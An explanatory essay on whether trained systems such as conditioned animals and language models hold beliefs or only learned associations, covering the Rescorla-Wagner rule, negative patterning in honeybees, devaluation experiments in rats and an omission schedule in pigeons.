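# How to tell understanding and belief from associative conditioning in learned systems

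## What does it mean to say that a trained system was only conditioned?

Animals and artificial neural networks both acquire much of their behaviour through training. A dog learns to sit when its owner says "sit" because sitting has brought it food. A language model, a neural network that produces text, learns to answer "France" when a user asks where Paris is because its developers trained it on an enormous amount of writing in which Paris and France often appear together. Philosophers and psychologists ask whether such training gives the learner something like beliefs, for instance that sitting brings food or that Paris is in France, or only a set of conditioned responses.

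A critic who calls either case "mere conditioning" accepts that the dog sits and that the model correctly places Paris in France, but disputes the cause. The critic denies that the dog sits because it wants food and believes sitting is a way to get it, and denies that the model's answer comes from a state that represents Paris as being in France. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) defend a view of this kind about large language models (LLMs) in *How LLMs Might Think*, arguing that if these models think at all, their thinking only moves along associative links. A link between the concepts PARIS and FRANCE makes one activate the other but has no meaning of its own, so it would produce the word "France" just as well in a learner that believed France was inside Paris.

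### Conditioning in animals

The idea of a learned link is much older than the experiments on it. John Locke coined the phrase "association of ideas" in 1700, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares association by repeated pairing to a footpath that gets firmer each time someone walks it. Locke distinguished connections that reason can trace from those that come from chance or custom. He thought the second kind were the root of madness, and the phrase "mere association" still carries some of his disapproval.

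An association is a learned link by which one state or stimulus tends to bring about another state or a response. Associative conditioning is learning in which paired events, or the consequences of behaviour, strengthen or weaken such links. Learning from paired events is called Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov. Meat powder makes a dog salivate without any training, so psychologists call the meat an unconditioned stimulus and the salivation an unconditioned response. Pavlov paired the meat with a neutral stimulus, such as a bell. After enough pairings, the bell alone made the dog salivate. The bell was then a conditioned stimulus, and salivating at it was a conditioned response.

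In instrumental conditioning (also called operant conditioning), the animal's behaviour affects the outcome, whereas nothing Pavlov's dog did affected whether the food came. Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" that opened when the cat lifted a lever. Cats have no instinct for lifting levers, but they came to do it because it opened the door. Thorndike generalised this result in his Law of Effect (1911), which holds that satisfaction after a response makes that response more likely in the same situation, and discomfort makes it less likely. The dog that sits for food has been instrumentally conditioned.

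Experimenters can also try to undo an association. In extinction, they repeatedly present the bell without the food until the salivation fades. In counterconditioning, they pair the stimulus with something of the opposite value, such as a shock instead of a treat. It is still unclear whether extinction breaks the old link or only adds a newer, stronger one that overrides it, and faded responses sometimes return.

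These terms describe what an experimenter does and how the animal's behaviour then changes, but they do not settle what has changed inside the animal. So even for Pavlov's dog, saying that it was conditioned only begins to explain its behaviour. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) quotes a 1988 survey by Robert Rescorla, a leading researcher on conditioning, who concluded that animals in these experiments learn relations among events and represent those events in complex ways. Rescorla wrote that the classical picture, in which a new stimulus simply takes over an old response, "clearly will not do".

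### Training a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, or "neurons", in layers. An input layer receives numbers that encode a text or an image, an output layer delivers the result, and the layers in between are the hidden layers. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function:

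a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and a is the unit's activation. Training consists of changing the weights, which at first hold almost no information about the task.

For a language model the main task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text so far is "Paris is the capital of". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and say it gives "France" a probability of 0.2. A loss function turns this into a measure of error. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next, which is about 1.6 here and would be only about 0.1 if the network had given "France" a probability of 0.9. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how the loss L would change with a small change in each weight, and gradient descent moves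 every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

The learning rate, η, keeps the steps small. The procedure repeats over texts that often total trillions of words. Nobody writes a rule about capital cities into the network. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, so that it favours replies people find helpful and honest.

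Training does resemble conditioning. Rothschild compares next-token prediction to Pavlovian conditioning, since in both the learner's internal states come to mirror which events follow which in the world, and compares learning from reward to instrumental conditioning. Trained systems also learn by small corrections of error, as learners do under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an influential model of Pavlovian learning.

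On the simplest description, Pavlov's dog acquires one link from bell to saliva, whereas a trained network has many layers of features between input and output. Features are internal variables that respond to some property of the input. A feature may be a single neuron or a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons. In image classifiers, early layers respond to edges and textures and later ones to parts of objects, though Rothschild cautions that such a neat hierarchy may not hold in other domains. Language models have context-sensitive features, whose response to one part of the input depends on the rest. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a mechanism called attention mixes information about "class" into the network's encoding of "it". In a sentence about a dog, the network would encode "it" differently.

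### Belief, desire and understanding

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Most accounts identify beliefs by their role in thought and action. Evidence produces and revises beliefs, which serve as premises in reasoning and combine with desires to guide action. A dog that wanted food and believed that sitting brings it would have a reason to sit.

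Beliefs and desires are both intentional states, which in philosophy means only that they are about something. The representational content of such a state is what it represents as being so, which determines what would make it correct or mistaken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes belief from desire by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is for the world to fit it. If a dog believes there is food in an empty bowl, its belief is false. If it wants food in the empty bowl, its desire is unsatisfied, but the dog has made no mistake. A bare association, such as the link between SALT and PEPPER, can be strong or weak, but it has no conditions that would make it true or satisfied.

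Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Representationalists require an internal state with the right content and role, while interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Someone who denies that a system was merely conditioned may therefore be right on one view and wrong on the other, given the same facts.

Understanding requires more than true belief. A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that items of knowledge can be isolated in this way, whereas the parts of what we understand are connected. Many philosophers take these connections to be causes or, more broadly, relations of dependence. Duncan Pritchard gives the case of a child whose fire chief tells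 him that faulty wiring burned down his house. The child now has a true, well-founded belief about the cause, but if he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, he does not understand why the house burned. Strevens (2024) describes what is missing as a grasp of the explanation, and ties grasping a property to the ability to recognise instances of it. On this account, a child who could not tell faulty wiring from sound wiring would have little more than the chief's words.

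Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), apply the contrast to machines with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt². On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with test scores has to prefer LOOK-UP. But for a fall of 1.5 seconds, EQUATION returns about 11 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing because its table has entries only for whole seconds. If the Moon's gravity is substituted for the Earth's, EQUATION still works, but every entry in the table is wrong. LOOK-UP's deficiency seems to be that it fails in these new cases, which a higher score on the original test would never reveal.

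Belief and understanding are both distinct from consciousness. People are conscious of few of their beliefs at any given moment, and a fluent speaker may know rules of grammar that she could never state. Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding; conspiracy theorists, for example, often have the feeling without the understanding. But John Searle held that mental states must be at least potentially conscious, and some recent philosophers think understanding needs conscious imagination. Chen and colleagues treat experience as an extra requirement that a theory of understanding may add or leave out. The question here is about belief and understanding without that requirement, so an experiment could establish that a dog has beliefs and still leave open what, if anything, the dog feels.

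### Four meanings of "associative"

The charge of mere conditioning tends to run several claims together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* distinguishes four.

- **Learning:** the system acquired its states by picking up what went with what in its past.
- **Structure:** what it stores are bare links. A link between GREEN and TOUCAN takes a thinker from one concept to the other, whereas the thought that a certain toucan is green ascribes a colour to a bird.
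- **Transitions:** one thought leads to the next because a link joins them, and not because of their logical form. Someone might pass from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho" merely because Idaho and cold go together in that person's mind.
- **Implementation:** the underlying machinery consists of nodes with connections of varying strength, as in a neural network.

Associative learning can produce structures that are not associative. Suppose a child's father makes dinner every time he comes home. The child may form a link between father and dinner, but could also form the thought that if daddy is home, dinner will come soon. That thought can be false, and unlike the link, it lets the child infer that daddy is not home if no dinner is on the way.

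Associative training also does not entail associative transitions. Rothschild writes of language models, "What associationist training produces, however, is not itself associationist," and a small experiment that Millière and Buckner describe gives the remark some support. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to trace the values of variables through short programs in which one variable could take its value from another. Early in training, the network relied on shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a general mechanism that routes information in the same way whatever the variables and values are. Gradient descent had produced a procedure that follows the structure of the program instead of replaying stored pairs. This one case is enough to refute the entailment, but a network built for one formal task is weak evidence about models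 trained on ordinary text, and it is an open question whether the procedure amounts to inference in a strict sense.

Whether a system's machinery is associative is a separate question from whether its learning or thinking is. An ordinary computer program can apply a conditioning rule by storing the strengths in a table and updating them with explicit arithmetic, so associative learning doesn't require associative hardware. Conversely, a network of weighted connections can implement a classical computer, and many who think the mind manipulates symbols accept that the brain is an associative network that does this. Gottlieb and colleagues agree that language models are trivially associative in their implementation, and that this settles nothing about how they think. Knowing how a system was trained therefore establishes only one of the four claims and leaves the others to investigate, unless,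 as some critics argue, the training objective itself limits what a network can become.

This is why Gottlieb and colleagues offer a separate test for transitions. On their account, extinction and counterconditioning can change associations, but reasons cannot. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that poison, not the fish, caused the illness. Gottlieb and colleagues classify further training on text as extinction and training on human ratings as counterconditioning, and conclude that a language model's transitions are probably associative. But the same kinds of training could also change beliefs. Fifty rings of the bell without food will weaken an association, but they are also good evidence that the bell no longer predicts food, so a creature with beliefs would change its mind. Conversation seems a better place to look for a response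 to reasons. They grant that learning from examples in a prompt does not look much like associative learning, but they deny that it is rational, partly because the weights stay fixed and a new belief would require them to change. That requirement is plausible for standing beliefs, which are stored, but less obvious for a belief that lasts only as long as a conversation.

Three criteria apply more directly to what training has produced. Representational content requires an internal state that is about something and could be mistaken about it, such as a state that would be wrong if Paris were in Italy. Counterfactual sensitivity requires behaviour that changes appropriately across situations that differ from those in training, as EQUATION's answers do on the Moon. Systematicity requires that a system which can process some combinations of concepts can also process structurally related ones.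 For example, anyone who can think that Audrey wronged Max can also think that Max wronged Audrey.

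## What can elemental association learn, and what can it not?

A critic who says that an animal or a network was only conditioned may mean that it learned by elemental association. In this very simple kind of learning, each element of a stimulus has its own strength, and the strengths add up when several elements appear together. Psychologists have an exact rule for how these strengths change, so anyone can work out on paper which tasks such a learner could master. Honeybees can master some tasks that it could not.

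### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the rule in 1972. On each trial, the strength V of every cue that is present changes as follows:

change in V = α × (λ − ΣV)

Here ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. The outcome, λ, is 1 if the food or shock comes and 0 if it does not, and α is a learning rate. Cues that are absent do not change. (In the full version, the learning rate depends on how noticeable the cue is and on the properties of the outcome.)

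Suppose a light comes before a shock and α is 0.2. The light's strength starts at 0, rises to 0.2 after one trial and 0.36 after two, and levels off near 1. The steps shrink because the shock becomes less surprising with each trial. If the shocks then stop, λ is 0 and the strength falls back towards 0, which is how the rule models extinction.

The rule's best-known success is explaining blocking, which Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. If a rat has already learned that a light signals a shock, and a tone is then added to the light before the shock, the rat learns little about the tone, however often the tone and shock occur together. A rat that meets the light and tone together from the start does learn about the tone, so pairing alone can't explain how much a rat learns about a cue. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) traces the explanation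 to Kamin's intuition that animals learn about events only to the extent that those events surprise them. The rule represents surprise as an error. After training with the light alone, the light's strength is 1 and the tone's is 0, so the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 and neither strength changes. Without that earlier training, the strengths of two equally noticeable cues rise together until each reaches 0.5.

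Even adding up associative strengths can produce behaviour that looks like reasoning. Pigeons trained to choose A over B, B over C and so on will also choose an earlier item over a later one when the two have never appeared together. A person might work this out by inference, but a pigeon can make the same choice without inference if training has left the earlier item with more strength. Siegel and Allan cite Clive Wynne's 1995 conclusion that a model based on the Rescorla-Wagner rule could account for every such result then published.

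The rule also has many known failures. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, cites a review that listed 18 successes and 23 failures, and notes that the newer models are more complicated and have their own shortcomings.

### The same rule in a neural network

The Rescorla-Wagner rule also trains the simplest kind of neural network, one with an input layer and an output unit but no hidden layer. Let each input x be 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the output y be the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The delta rule, a standard training method for such networks, changes each weight as follows:

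change in w = η × (t − y) × x

Here t is the target output and η is the learning rate. If each weight is the strength of a cue and the target is the outcome, the two rules are the same. The output y is then ΣV, and multiplying by x leaves the weights of absent cues unchanged. Sutton and Barto noted the equivalence in 1981, and Dawson extends the proof to networks that pass the sum through a curved function. Gradient descent in this network also gives the delta rule when the loss is half the squared error, ½(t − y)². Because the two rules are equivalent, an elemental learner cannot learn anything that a one-layer network cannot represent.

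### Negative patterning

In negative patterning, food follows cue A alone and cue B alone, but not A and B together. The animal must learn to respond to each cue alone but not to the pair. An elemental learner cannot do this because it adds the strengths of the cues that are present. If A and B both have positive strengths, their sum is larger than either, so the learner responds most to the pair, even though the pair never brings food.

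With equal numbers of the three kinds of trial, the strengths settle at 1/3 each. On a trial with A alone, the error is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which pushes A's strength up. On a trial with the pair, the error is 0 − 2/3 = −2/3, which pushes it down by the same amount. The learner therefore predicts 1/3 for each cue and 2/3 for the pair, when it should predict less for the pair than for either cue. Neither more training nor a different mix of trials corrects this. *Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* describes a procedure in which each bee has 32 trials. Blue stripes and green stripes bring sugar, and a blue-green pattern, which appears twice as often as either colour, brings none. On that schedule the strengths settle at 1/5, so the prediction for the blue-green pattern is 2/5, still higher than for either colour alone.

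Elemental association can solve negative patterning if the cage or maze, which is present on every trial, also counts as a cue. If the cage had a strength of 2, and A and B each had a strength of −1, the total would be 1 for each cue alone and 0 for the pair, as required. Dawson points out that this solution fails once training includes blank trials, with no cue and no food, because the cage's strength would have to be both 2 and 0. Animals do spend time in the cage between trials without being fed, so a fair simulation should include blank trials. With them, negative patterning is the problem computer scientists call XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two things is present.

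To fix this problem in their own model, Wagner and Rescorla proposed that A and B together produce an extra, configural cue, X, which neither produces alone. As George (2018) explains in *Stimulus similarity affects patterning discrimination learning*, the strengths then settle at 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for X, so the total for the pair is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The rule for changing strengths is unchanged, but this is configural learning, because the pair's significance is no longer the sum of A's and B's. But the proposal does not explain where X comes from. Ten cues can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and twenty can form over a million, so an animal could hardly have a cue ready for every combination it might meet.

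### How a network builds its own configural cues

A hidden unit can do the work of X. Let a be 1 if A is present and 0 if it is absent, and let b do the same for B. The network then computes:

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = a + b − 2h

The hidden unit h adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, and it stays at 0 if the result is negative. It is active only when both cues are present, and then it subtracts 2 from the output.

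| Cues present | Correct answer | Elemental prediction | h | Output with hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This unit is the simplest example of a context-sensitive feature. Adding A raises h from 0 to 1 if B is present and has no effect on h if B is absent. In an elemental learner, adding A always changes the total by the same amount.

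Nobody has to design h, because backpropagation also adjusts the weights that lead into hidden units. Suppose that, partway through training, the network's output is a + b − h, and it wrongly predicts 1 for the pair. Gradient descent makes the weight from h to the output more negative, say −1.1 instead of −1. Because that weight is negative, a larger h would also reduce the error, so gradient descent raises the weights into h as well. The direct weights from A and B fall a little, but trials with A or B alone raise them again. A network this small can get stuck with some starting weights, and networks with more hidden units have more chances of finding a solution.

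Language models also get context-sensitive features from attention. The network converts the current state of each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update "bank" in "river bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" with the key for each of the two words, entry by entry, and adds up the products to give each word a score. It then turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, averages the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the state of "bank". If the scores were 2 for "river" and 0 for "bank", the proportions would be 0.88 and 0.12, so most of what the network adds would come from "river". In "savings bank", it could come from "savings" instead, which would leave "bank" in a different state. Since each score depends on both words, "river" does not contribute with the same strength everywhere. Researchers have to examine a large model's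 activations to find out which features it forms in this way.

### Configural learning in animals

Honeybees, whose brains have about a million neurons, can solve negative patterning. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, reviews experiments in which a hungry bee is held in place with its head parts free to move. Sugar water on the antennae makes the bee extend its tongue, and if an odour regularly comes just before the sugar, the bee learns to extend its tongue to the odour alone. In negative patterning, two odours are each followed by sugar when presented separately but not when mixed, and bees learn to respond more to the single odours than to the mixture.

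In one of these experiments, from 2015, Devaud and colleagues injected an anaesthetic into the bees' mushroom bodies, brain structures that combine information from several senses. The treated bees could not learn negative patterning, although bees injected with salt water could. Both groups learned a similar task in which odours A and B brought sugar and a mixture of two other odours, C and D, did not, so the anaesthetic had not simply stopped the bees from smelling or learning. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* reports a similar result from a model of the bee's odour pathways that lacks these structures. The model learned positive patterning, in which only the mixture brings sugar (p = 0.003), but it did not reliably distinguish the mixture from its components in negative patterning (p = 0.23). Adding up strengths would give the same result. The strengths settle at 1/3 each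 in both kinds of patterning, so the prediction is higher for the mixture than for either odour alone, which is correct only in positive patterning.

Mansur, Rodrigues and Mota (2018), in *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees*, found that bees also succeed when A is a light and B is an odour. This answers a possible objection to experiments that use two odours, which may blend into what is, for the bee, a third odour. The bee would then have three separate stimuli to learn about and no need for a configural cue. A light and an odour cannot blend before they reach the bee.

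An animal could also pass a negative patterning test by adding up associative strengths. Dawson describes a network with no hidden units whose output unit responds only to middling totals, so that it is active when the total is 1 and almost inactive when it is 0 or 2. A bee might likewise respond to one stimulus but not to two. Negative patterning therefore rules out elemental association only if responding increases with total strength. Biconditional discrimination at least prevents an animal from succeeding by counting, because every compound has two elements. Reward follows the compounds AB and CD but not AC or BD, so each element is rewarded half the time. Adding strengths also fails, because the totals for AB and CD together equal those for AC and BD together, whatever the individual strengths are. Bees learn this task with odours and with visual patterns.

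### What does the animal store?

Psychologists disagree about how animals solve such problems. In the added-cue account, the response to the pair still depends on the separate strengths of A and B. In John Pearce's configural theory, each whole pattern has its own unit with a single link to the outcome, and a pattern also partly activates the units for similar patterns. Pearce's formula makes the similarity of A to the pair 0.5. After negative patterning, the units for A, B and the pair have strengths of 2, 2 and −2. The prediction is then 2 − (0.5 × 2) = 1 for A alone and −2 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 0 for the pair.

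Since both accounts predict the same final behaviour, experimenters compare how quickly animals learn different versions of the task. George describes a version with an extra cue, C, on every trial, so that food follows CD and CE but not CDE. According to Pearce's theory, C should slow learning because it makes the patterns more alike. According to the added-cue account, C should speed up learning because it gives CDE a higher total early in training, so the missing food produces a larger error and the configural cue becomes negative sooner. Pigeons trained with visual stimuli learned more slowly with C, as Pearce's theory predicts, but an experiment on blinking in rabbits favoured the added-cue account. Redhead and Curtis (2013) found that people learned more slowly with C when all the stimuli were visual, and faster with C when the stimuli came from different senses.

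George tested whether the similarity of the stimuli could explain the difference. In four experiments, people learned to predict outcomes from visual patterns. When the stimuli in the patterns looked very different, the results fitted a version of Pearce's theory, and when they looked alike, the results were closer to elemental theories. This is surprising because Pearce's theory had done best with stimuli from a single sense, which are presumably more alike than a light and a sound. George concludes that neither kind of theory easily explains all the results. In bees, experiments designed to separate the two accounts favour the added-cue account.

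Wagner and Brandon later proposed that some elements of a cue are active only when the cue appears alone, and others only when it appears with other cues. Their model is usually classed as elemental because the strengths still add up, but these elements are context-sensitive features. In all of these theories, A's contribution depends to some extent on the cues that accompany it. The remaining dispute is about how much of a cue's representation changes when other cues appear.

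### Sameness and difference

Negative patterning concerns particular stimuli, and an animal could solve it without learning anything that applies to new ones. In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues tested whether honeybees could learn a relation. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the design. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and passed a sample at the entrance. For one group the sample was blue or yellow, and for another it was a grating of vertical or horizontal stripes. The bee then chose between two stimuli, one in each arm, and found sugar only at the one that matched the sample. The matching stimulus switched sides at random.

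After 60 training trials, the bees trained on colours saw the gratings for the first time, and the bees trained on gratings saw the colours. Both groups chose the stimulus that matched the sample. Lee's news report, *same difference* (2001), gives p < 0.0001 for the bees' learning to match colours. The bees also transferred matching between odours and colours. In a separate task, they learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample and applied that to new stimuli too.

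A link between blue and sugar cannot explain this, because during training blue was the right choice only when the sample was blue. A stored list of configurations such as "blue, then blue" cannot explain it either, because the list would have no entry for gratings. Some critics suggested that the bees were showing flower constancy, the tendency of a foraging bee to keep visiting the same kind of flower. Giurfa replies that flower constancy depends on finding food at the flower, but the bees never found food at the sample. He adds that flower constancy could not explain why bees also learned to choose the different stimulus. The bees were experienced foragers and may already have had useful representations, but on some of these tasks their choices were random at first.

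Giurfa concludes that simple associative learning is not enough, since it would apply only to the stimuli used in training. But the bees could have associated sugar with a more general feature. According to *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, some cells in the mushroom bodies respond less to an odour when it is repeated. If something similar happens with colours and patterns, a stimulus the bee has just seen would produce a weaker signal than a new one, whatever it looked like. Bees could then learn to match by associating weak signals with sugar, and to choose the different stimulus by associating strong signals with sugar. Giurfa also describes a simulated network, built on the anatomy of the mushroom bodies, that reproduces both results and other kinds of associative learning. So the bees learned something that applies to new stimuli, but they may have learned it by conditioning.

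### Association without elements

Context-sensitive features rule out elemental association but not association in general. A table with three entries (food after A, food after B, no food after A and B together) solves negative patterning, and each entry only links a pattern to an outcome. Pearce's theory is much like this table, except that similar entries affect one another.

Delamater (2011), in *At the Interface of Learning and Cognition*, uses "association" even more broadly. Delamater counts even networks that reproduce complex human thinking as associative, because they work by excitation, inhibition and associative strength, and holds that behaviour that looks like inference could emerge from these. Delamater considers the brain associative in the same sense, so association in this broad sense, like associative implementation, does not count against a network having beliefs. A critic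 who says "mere association" must mean something narrower, such as a stored table.

Negative patterning alone cannot show whether a learner has only a table. Suppose food also follows a third cue, C, on its own, and A and C then appear together for the first time. The table has no entry for this pair, but a network with a hidden unit that responds to any two cues together would predict no food.

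## How do psychologists tell belief-guided action from a conditioned response in animals?

A honeybee can learn which combinations of odours bring sugar, but this does not show whether it extends its tongue because it expects and wants sugar or because the odour simply triggers the movement. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way to tell such cases apart, which they defended in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). By their criterion, an animal's action is intentional only if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome.

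A hungry rat presses a lever for food pellets. The intentional explanation is that the rat presses because it wants pellets and believes that pressing produces them. Philosophers call this step from a belief and a desire to an action a practical inference. The rival explanation, which goes back to Thorndike's Law of Effect, is that each pellet has strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. On this account, the lever now triggers the movement, and the rat need not represent pellets.

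Both explanations predict that the rat will press the lever, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. To test for the belief, the experimenter changes the causal contingency, which is how pressing affects the delivery of food. If pressing starts to prevent pellets, a rat that was pressing to get them should learn this and stop. To test for the desire, the experimenter changes the value of the outcome. If the pellets become disgusting, a rat that presses to get them should press less, even before a press has brought it a disgusting one. A rat with only a link from lever to movement should keep pressing. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that neither belief nor desire explains behaviour without the other, so an experimenter needs both tests. For example, a rat may ignore the lever because it doesn't know how to get pellets or because it doesn't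 want any.

### Changing the value of the outcome

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported two experiments of this kind. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave them pellets without the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received pellets and injections at separate times, so these rats had no reason to avoid the pellets. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed less than the comparison group.

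The lever had to deliver nothing in the final test, because getting a disgusting pellet after each press could have weakened the link between the lever and the movement. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced these pellets, and that these pellets were now bad. A link from lever to movement cannot explain the result, because the rats became ill without pressing anything.

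Experimenters can also reduce the value of a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. They then had 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. They drank about the same amount before both tests, so general fullness cannot explain the difference.

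Changing what an animal needs is less straightforward. Suppose a rat has learned to press for sucrose solution while hungry, and the experimenter then makes it thirsty instead. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that this switch altered rats' pressing only if the rats had already had a chance to consume both sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty, even though one would expect a thirsty rat to want the solution more than dry food. A rat that has drunk the solution only when hungry has had no chance to discover how good it is for thirst, and psychologists call this kind of discovery incentive learning.

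Heyes and Dickinson use this finding to warn about negative results. An experimenter who did not know about incentive learning would see that thirst made no difference to the rat's pressing and wrongly conclude that the pressing did not depend on a desire. So if an animal fails the value test, either its behaviour is not intentional or the experimenter has changed the wrong thing.

### Do actions turn into habits?

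Adams also found that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many later experiments replicated the finding that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but not after overtraining. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit, although the rat makes the same movement at both stages.

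Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training produces habits indirectly, by making behavior steady. Early in training, a rat's rate of lever pressing varies, and the amount of food it gets varies too. After long training it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. If this explanation is right, habits should also form quickly whenever pressing faster earns little extra food, and Dickinson reported that they do. An experiment in which people performed actions to see video clips is consistent with this explanation. Some participants could choose between two actions during training, while others had only one available at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed everyone one of the clips until they tired of it. Participants who had been able to choose now avoided the action that produced that clip,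 while the others picked both actions equally.

More recent results also suggest that long training does not reliably produce habits:

- Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, and tested the last group again after 15 more days. Rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not in its initial or late stages. At the start, they may not yet have learned what pressing produced.
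- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to its value after 50 sessions, and again after at least 100. Some individual rats became less sensitive over that time, and others became more so.
- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial. Thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session of this training, but they became insensitive within six.
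- *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people. In one of them, extended training at avoiding shocks made people respond more, but they did so for shocks that could still occur and for shocks that no longer could.

The last result is hard to interpret, because the group with brief training may not have practised enough for a fair comparison. Still, the number of training trials, even if it is in the thousands, is not enough to tell whether an animal now acts from habit, because that also depends on the cues, the schedule of rewards and the individual animal.

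### What the value test leaves open

Sensitivity to value rules out a bare link from stimulus to movement, but it does not establish a belief about what an action causes, because Pavlovian responses can also be sensitive to value. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, a lever appears shortly before food arrives, and the food comes whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, respond to the lever by going to the food cup. The experimenters expected extended training to make goal-trackers insensitive to devaluation, but these rats approached less when they were full of the food, after both limited and extended training. Approaching had no effect on whether the food came, so the rats could not have learned a true belief that it did. If the lever brings the food to mind and the food no longer appeals, the rat has less reason to approach,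 or just a weaker impulse to do so.

A similar explanation could apply to the rats of Adams and Dickinson. If the rat has a link from pressing to pellets, and pellets are now linked to illness, then the thought of pressing could disgust the rat and keep it from pressing. On this explanation, the rat has some representation of the pellets, which the Law of Effect does not require, but it need not believe that pressing *causes* pellets. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016), in *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, note that associative accounts do not specify how two events are connected. A link between pressing and pellets could form because pressing causes pellets or because both have a common cause, just as a link between PARIS and FRANCE does not specify which is inside the other. An experimenter therefore has to change the causal relation to find out whether an animal registers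 it.

### The pigeon that pecks away its food

In an omission schedule, a stimulus signals food, but the animal loses the food if it responds to the stimulus. Heyes and Dickinson illustrate this with one pigeon's record.

1. Before the omission schedule begins, a small visual stimulus reliably precedes food, and the pigeon comes to approach the stimulus and peck at it.
2. The experimenter now withholds the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecks. At first it pecks on every trial, so it gets nothing.
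3. Since the stimulus no longer precedes food, it loses its attraction, and the pecking dies out.
4. Once the pigeon stops pecking, food follows the stimulus again.
5. The stimulus regains its attraction, so the pigeon pecks at it and loses the food again.

The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson write that it can often continue indefinitely. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the associative strength of the stimulus falls on trials without food and rises on trials with food, so pecking must fall and rise too if it depends on that strength. This explanation doesn't include any representation of how pecking affects the food.

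A belief that pecking brings food would not produce this pattern. The belief should weaken when the pigeon pecks and gets nothing. Trials on which the pigeon gets food without pecking give it no reason to form the belief again, yet it resumes pecking after them.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal might keep a belief that is only sometimes right. In an experiment by Hershberger, chicks kept running towards a food bowl although this was a poor way to reach it. Allen and Bekoff argued that if approaching still brought food about 30 per cent of the time, the chicks could reasonably have gone on believing that it works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that occasional success would explain steady pecking, but not pecking that returns because holding back has brought food. They add that the pigeon has not simply failed to discover what happens when it holds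 back, since that experience starts it pecking again.

This reply seems right about the belief that pecking brings food. But the pigeon might still believe that the stimulus signals food, and the returning food would be good evidence that it does. So the cycle is evidence against one explanation of the pecking, but it doesn't show that pigeons have no beliefs. We also can't infer much from it about lever pressing in rats, which may have a different cause.

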